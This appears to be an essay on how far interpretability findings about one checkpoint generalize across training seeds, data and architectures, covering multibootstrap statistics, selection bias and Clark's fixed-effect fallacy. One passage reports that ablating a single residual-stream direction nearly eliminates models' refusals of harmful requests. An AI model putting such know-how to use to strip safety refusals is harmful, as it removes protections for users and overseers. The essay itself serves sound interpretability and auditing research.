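Descriptions of functions, timing and overall proportions hold up best across runs, and descriptions of particular components hold up worst. This is probably because every run has the same data and the same objective. Knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one whatever the initial weights are, so training tends to produce a head that provides this information. The architecture also adds constraints, such as requiring an induction head to be in a later layer than the previous-token head whose output it uses. Neither the data nor the architecture favors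 one head over others in the same layer, so which of them performs a given function depends on the seed.

The results at the top of the table might have been worse for other mechanisms. Trott picked previous-token heads because they are simple, useful and likely to appear even in small models. Mechanisms for rarer tasks may be absent from some runs, especially where behavior varies between seeds, as it does on HANS. The retrained language models were also small, with at most 410 million weights.

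Vague descriptions are also more likely to hold in every run than precise ones. Any head in any layer can satisfy "some head attends to the previous token", while only one neuron can satisfy a claim about a particular neuron. A functional description is informative only if some networks fail to meet it. The description of previous-token attention is informative because the same networks lacked a strong head of this type before about step 500.

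## When a finding about one checkpoint supports a claim about the recipe

Trott borrows a distinction from psychology between idiographic research, which describes one individual, and nomothetic research, which looks for laws that hold across individuals. Work on a circuit in a single checkpoint can be either. Reporting that certain heads in GPT-2 Small copy names is idiographic, but concluding that transformers solve the task this way is nomothetic and needs evidence from more than one network. The table orders five claims by how broadly they apply.

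| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint uses the mechanism | Interventions on fresh inputs, with controls, repeated with several analysis seeds |
| Some run of this recipe produces it | The same evidence from any one run |
| Most runs produce it | A count over independent runs, at least five if all of them show it |
| It has a certain effect in the average run | A table of seeds by inputs, with an interval that covers both |
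| This architecture produces it with other data and settings | Runs that vary the data and settings, or a proof from the architecture |

Even the narrowest claim needs careful controls. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, and maps of the inputs that most affect an output, gave plausible interpretations of untrained networks with random weights. Running the same method on an untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful check. Biderman and colleagues also recommend testing an explanation on unfamiliar inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but an easier shortcut would fail.

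Once we have established that one checkpoint has a mechanism, we know that the recipe can produce it, which refutes the claim that no run does. Similarly, a single run without the mechanism refutes the claim that every run has it.

He and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry inside one network. Finding one small set of heads that works is enough to show that such a set can suffice for a task, but showing that no smaller set would do means ruling out every smaller set. Testing all the pairs of heads in one model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Each model has only 56,280 to 165,600 pairs, whereas a recipe has a practically unlimited number of possible runs, so no amount of testing can prove that all the runs share a mechanism.

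The claims about most runs and about the average run don't imply each other. If disabling a set of heads lowers the score by 40 points in 30% of runs and has no effect in the rest, the average drop is 12 points, although most runs don't depend on those heads.

### How often does the mechanism appear?

Suppose that a share $p$ of a recipe's runs contain the mechanism. The probability that $n$ independent runs all contain it is $p^n$. If all of them do, the exact 95% lower bound on the share is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

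$$p_L = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The table gives this bound, along with the corresponding one for studies in which a single run lacks the mechanism.

| Runs examined | Lower bound if all show it | Lower bound if all but one show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 25 | 89% | 82% |

One run therefore rules out only shares below 5%. Five is the smallest number of runs that can support a claim about most runs, because the bound for four is 47%. If one run is an exception, the researcher needs eight. Showing that more than 90% of runs have the mechanism takes 29 runs without an exception, four more than MultiBERTs contains. (These bounds are one-sided. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is further down, at 69% for ten runs.)

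It is just as hard to show that a recipe doesn't produce a mechanism. If none of ten runs contains the mechanism, as many as 26% of the recipe's runs could still contain it.

The run in which a researcher discovered the mechanism shouldn't count toward the total, because a researcher who was exploring for anything interesting would have written about something else if that run had lacked the mechanism. If the original Pythia run suggested the hypothesis, only the nine added seeds can test it, and the bound is 72% instead of 74%. If the researcher has only a single checkpoint, no runs remain to test the hypothesis, and even the 5% bound is lost.

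Pooling evidence from several recipes supports a claim only about their average. A sharp rise in attention to the previous token appeared in all nine seeds at each of the four Pythia sizes that Trott studied. For any one size, the lower bound on the share of seeds that show the rise is 72%. For the average share across the four sizes, it is $0.05^{1/36}$, or 92%. The pooled bound holds even if the shares differ, because for a given average, the probability that all 36 runs show the rise is highest when the four shares are equal.

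All these bounds assume that each run's verdict is correct, which is uncertain for runs close to the threshold.

### When the average describes no run

An average is a poor summary when runs fall into separate groups. In Pythia 14M, the strongest previous-token heads form in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others, so an average depth of 3.5 wouldn't correspond to any layer. Trott suggests that different runs may settle into different stable arrangements.

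An average over seeds can fail to describe any individual run, and adding seeds makes this harder to notice. Suppose that ablating a component lowers the score by 20 points in 13 of 25 runs and has no effect in the other 12. The average drop is 10.4 points, and resampling the seeds gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 14. This is a sound estimate of the average, but no run has a drop within that interval. With 100 runs, the interval would be half as wide and still contain none of the individual results.

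Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that chance differences between runs often lead to distinct clusters of behavior near the point where an ability first emerges. Other studies have linked these clusters to different internal mechanisms. The simplest safeguard is to plot one point for each run. If the plot shows two groups, the share of runs in each is usually more informative than the overall mean.

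A small suite may also miss a group completely. If one run in five uses an alternative mechanism, a study with five seeds has a 33% chance of containing no example of it. With ten seeds, the chance is still 11%.

### Putting a mechanism through the multibootstrap

Accuracy has a natural value for each seed and input. For a mechanistic finding, a researcher has to construct one, which takes four steps.

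1. Before looking at the runs, write a rule that picks out the component by what it does, with no reference to layer or head numbers.
2. Split the inputs in two and apply the rule to every seed, using only the first half.
3. On the second half, measure how much ablating the chosen component lowers the score, compared with ablating matched components.
4. Resample the seeds and the inputs from the second half.

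Let $H_i$ be the set of heads that the rule selects in seed $i$, and let $C_{i1}, \dots, C_{iK}$ be $K$ random sets of other heads, with the same number in each layer as $H_i$. If $\ell(x_j, f_i \setminus H)$ is the score of network $i$ on input $j$ after ablating the heads in $H$, the value in the cell is

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(x_j, f_i\setminus C_{ik}) - \ell(x_j, f_i\setminus H_i).$$

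A positive value means removing the selected heads did more damage than removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. The estimand is the average of these values over all inputs of this kind and all runs the recipe could produce.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed much of this procedure with six seeds of a 51-million-weight model trained on simple stories. Some stories included a secret code that the model later had to recall. The rule selected heads whose output at the moment of recall became much more varied during training, a sign that a head has begun to respond to the content of the text. It selected four heads in layer 0 in one seed, and four to six heads in layers 5 to 7 in each of the other five. A rule based on the layer found in that one seed would have missed the heads in the others.

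The paper gives detailed ablation results for two of the seeds, at different stages of training.

| | Intact | Selected heads ablated | Matched heads ablated | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 | 84.3% | 15.1% | 84.7% | 69.6 |
| Seed 271 | 52.6% | 27.3% | 51.8% | 24.5 |

The effects are large in both runs, and the matched ablations did almost nothing. These controls are needed because removing heads can damage the model in general. In seed 42, for example, ablating all 16 heads in layer 0 reduced recall only slightly further, to 12.9%, but made the model far worse at predicting ordinary text.

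The same experiment shows the problem with using a control from other layers. The paper's text reports that ablating seed 42's four layer-0 heads in the seed 271 network lowered its accuracy to 25.1%, and concludes that both seeds use those heads. (A figure caption in the paper instead reports no effect when one seed's heads are ablated in another.) But the control for seed 271 removed heads from layers 6 and 7, so the drop could mean that this network is sensitive to losing any four heads in layer 0. Head numbers are arbitrary across seeds, so this explanation is at least as plausible as the same function arising in the same four heads in both runs.

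When the bootstrap draws a seed, it should take the network together with the heads already selected in it, so the search need not run again in every resample. The random control sets should also be drawn with their seed, and averaging over several of them keeps one unlucky choice from distorting a whole row.

The split should keep related inputs together, with all prompts from a template in the same half. If one template generates 50 prompts that differ only in their names, and they are divided evenly between the halves, the second half is hardly new. The bootstrap also treats the first half of the inputs as fixed, so it doesn't show whether the rule would have selected different heads on another set. Swapping the two halves and repeating the analysis is an easy way to check.

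### Reused inputs and missing runs

Without the split, an analysis can find a mechanism where none exists. Suppose a network has 144 heads, none of which matters for the task, and the measured effect of each has a standard error of 1 point. The largest of the 144 measured effects will be about 2.6 points on average. The same head would show an effect near zero if measured again on new inputs.

Adding seeds doesn't help, because the same selection happens in every run. With 25 seeds and independent errors, the average of the largest effects would still be about 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 2.5 to 2.8, so the study would report with high confidence a mechanism that doesn't exist.

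He and colleagues avoid this in their audits of larger models by counting evidence for a set of heads only from prompts drawn after the search has proposed that set. They then test each successful set again on a separate sample. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* seems to have selected and ablated heads on the same 2,000 examples. The bias there is probably small, since the selection rule didn't use ablation effects and the drop in seed 42 is far too large for selection to explain. The risk of bias is greater in a study that ranks heads by their ablation effects and then reports those same effects.

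Dropping runs that don't clearly show the mechanism creates another bias, because those runs are evidence against the claim. Suppose that ablation lowers the score by 20 points in eight of ten runs and has no effect in the other two, where the researcher could find no clear example of the mechanism. The average drop over all ten runs is 16 points. Leaving out those two runs raises it to 20, and raises the lower bound on the share of runs with the mechanism from 49% to 69%.

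A good rule therefore returns a component in every run, even if it is a poor match. Where the mechanism is missing, the component's effect will be close to zero, and the run can stay in the table. A separate rule, set in advance, can still exclude runs for unrelated reasons, such as loss spikes. Keeping only the runs that learned the task can bias the result, because if a model needs the mechanism to learn the task, the remaining runs will be mostly those that have it.

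### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Clark named a version of this problem in psychology in his 1973 article *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A reading experiment might show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 people. Researchers treated the people as a sample from a population but the words as fixed, then drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Clark describes the resulting claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated" on *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, a Stanford University page about his research.

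Every person sees every word, so the data have the same structure as a table of seeds by inputs. In most interpretability research, prompts correspond to the people, because researchers sample many of them and calculate the uncertainty from their spread. The network corresponds to the words. Researchers usually study only one network, and they often draw conclusions about networks in general.

Clark's remedy combined two ordinary tests. One, $F_1$, treats only the people as a random sample, and the other, $F_2$, only the words. A cautious test for both is

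$$\min F' = \frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2},$$

which is always smaller than either of them. The same formula can be applied to the MultiBERTs comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias, where resampling seeds alone gave p = 0.005 and resampling occupations alone gave p = 0.053. Converting these to squared normal scores gives 6.6 and 2.6. Combining them gives 1.9, or a p-value of about 0.09. The multibootstrap's value was 0.132. The lower figure is what one would expect, because Clark's formula counts the interaction twice and the multibootstrap counts it about three times.

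Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that the one-way tests can produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended in extreme cases. They also showed that Clark's combined test is very conservative when words differ little or when people respond to the treatment in much the same way. The multibootstrap has a similar weakness when the seed and input effects are close to zero.

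The mistake persisted in fields that adopted the experiments without the statistical methods for analyzing them. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, examined 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 used several stimuli and that the researchers clearly meant to generalize beyond them. They knew of no such study that treated both people and stimuli as samples. They reanalyzed existing data and found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most datasets.

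In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli, which is a warning for anyone with many prompts and few networks. Where responses varied widely between stimuli, treating the stimuli as a sample reduced the standardized effect by 81% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by 41% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. Adding participants reduced the uncertainty reported by the standard analysis but provided no more information about other stimuli.

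### Why more seeds do not reach the architecture

Clark's argument extends to anything that researchers want to generalize over. *The generalizability crisis* applies it to psychology, where most studies also treat tasks and research sites as fixed. For neural networks, the corresponding factors are the training data, the optimizer and the other settings. The statistical remedy is much harder to apply to these.

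Training seeds are a rare case of actual random sampling. The recipe specifies the distribution of the initial weights and how the data are shuffled, and the software draws from both, so ten new seeds give a random sample of what the recipe can produce. Developers instead choose datasets and learning rates because they are available, affordable or known to work, and there is no agreed list of possible datasets from which to draw another.

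Let $\theta(A, D, h)$ be the average effect over all seeds for architecture $A$, training data $D$ and settings $h$. A seed suite estimates $\theta$ for one choice of $D$ and $h$, but a claim about the architecture also covers other choices. Training another thousand seeds would make the estimate for that one choice almost exact but provide no information about the others. If we treat datasets as random draws whose effects have variance $\sigma_D^2$, an average over $K$ datasets has an error variance of at least $\sigma_D^2/K$. A seed suite uses only one dataset, so its error variance is at least $\sigma_D^2$ however many seeds it includes.

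The settings can matter a great deal. Changing the optimizer altered how similar attention heads were across runs, and changing a network's width could switch its algorithm for modular addition. The language of the training text can matter too. Biderman and colleagues note that this text is often at least 90% English for well-documented models, yet papers on these models usually make claims about language models in general. They cite evidence that models trained identically learn some languages more easily than others. Every PolyPythias run used the same mostly English collection, so comparing the runs can't reveal such a difference.

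Evidence about an architecture therefore has to come from deliberate variation. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a small induction circuit, usually of three to six heads, in all six pretrained models it examined. The models range from 124 million to 7 billion weights and differ in training text and some architectural features. By the formula above, if all six have the circuit, at least 61% of training runs would form it, averaged across the six recipes. These recipes are not a random sample from any population, so extending the claim to a seventh requires judging how similar it is to them.

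Continuing to train a finished model on new data is a weaker test. In the same paper, a GPT-2-style model kept the same five induction heads after its training text changed from one web collection to another. This is good evidence that the circuit survives such a change once it has formed, but a network trained from random weights on the second collection might have developed different induction heads.

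Some claims about an architecture can be established without training runs. For example, a head can use only the output of heads in earlier layers because of the order of the computation, so this holds for every seed and dataset. This constraint limits where a circuit can form, but it doesn't determine whether training will form one.

### The case for studying one checkpoint

A company that serves one set of weights to millions of people has little reason to care about seeds it never trained. Trott fully accepts that generalization isn't a concern if interpretability aims to describe individual models. He and colleagues provide a good example of such work, and an auditor of the five models they studied would learn nothing more about those models from another seed. The models refused most harmful requests, but removing a single direction from the residual stream cut the refusal rate from between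 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Certifying that each model's refusals depended on one direction took no more than 200 queries.

This argument is limited because developers keep replacing their models. Trott quotes an earlier essay by Olah and colleagues, who wrote that if mechanisms did not recur across networks, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Refusal in the next version of a model may depend on something else. In the same audits, models from one family recalled the capitals of countries almost perfectly, but the model with 1.5 billion weights needed two attention heads to do it, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three.

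Biderman and colleagues argue that explaining why a finished model gave a certain answer is useful for compliance and quality control, but doesn't explain why the model came to work that way. Knowing how the model developed can change the explanation of its answer. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object. When researchers examined only the final checkpoint, these neurons looked like the key to how the networks work. Later studies found that they can harm performance and are left over from an early stage of training.

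Even if software could find the circuits in any new model within hours, researchers would still need to generalize from the models already studied. Trott's reason is that they would need a theory of how models resemble each other, if only to make sense of the results. That is true for science but won't persuade an auditor. A more practical reason is that trusting the software on a new model means generalizing from the networks it was tested on. If its developers tested it only on networks that solve a task one way, it may overlook a network that solves the task another way.

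Theory can also support generalizing from one checkpoint to the recipe. If a mechanism helps with the task that every language model is trained on, as previous-token heads do, we may expect it to appear in every run. Trott thinks the most promising candidates are mechanisms that are closely tied to the training objective and operate on tokens rather than on categories people impose on the model.

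This argument is legitimate, but it rests mostly on the theory and very little on the checkpoint. Suppose a researcher already expects 95% of runs to have a mechanism, as confidently as if they had seen it in 19 of 20 runs. Finding it in one more run raises the expected share to 20 of 21, or 95.2%. Someone who doubts the theory will want to test it on runs that played no part in suggesting it.

Training pressure also acts on what a network achieves but doesn't determine how. All six models in the secret-code experiment learned the task, but they did not all use heads in the same layers. One could have predicted from the training objective that some heads would look back at the code, but not which layers they would be in or how many the network would need.

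Cost is the most common reason for relying on one run, and for the largest models it is a serious one. Trott concedes that most models have no public seeds, and that existing models reflect particular research and commercial interests and so aren't a representative sample of possible models. He argues that a question can still matter even if it is hard to investigate. He recommends working with existing open model families, and points out that more models are usable for studying where heads form, because this doesn't require checkpoints from throughout training.

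The compute needed for retraining explains why evidence is missing, but it doesn't make one run more informative. A researcher with a single large model can still make the narrower claim about that checkpoint, and can repeat the analysis on smaller models with relatively little compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with a hundredth of the weights, trained on a hundredth of the text, needs about one ten-thousandth of the compute. Twenty-five such runs would add 0.25% to the compute used for the large one and would show how much the mechanism varies at the smaller size. Applying that result to the large model assumes that the variation doesn't grow with scale. This is uncertain, because PolyPythias found loss spikes only at 410M.

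The last argument is that generalizing across seeds may not always be the right aim. Biderman and colleagues observe that averaging over seeds treats the details of each run as noise. For some questions, those details are what needs explaining. They give the example of tracing a model's behavior to its training data. One method estimates which examples would matter on average if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained. Another estimates how much each example influenced this particular model, given the order in which it saw them. The two methods measure different things, and their results can differ because examples seen late in training tend to have more influence.

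This is a good reason to choose the estimand deliberately, but it doesn't justify training only one model. With a single run, nobody can tell which details are peculiar to it. Biderman and colleagues themselves cite a study that trained hundreds of small models and used the differences between them to link particular attention patterns to how each model handled unfamiliar inputs. The two seeds in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* suggest a similar link. The network that relied only on layer 0 reached 33% accuracy on a harder version of the recall task, while the one with the more widely spread circuit reached 66%. A single run would not have revealed this difference, though two runs can't show that the circuit caused it.
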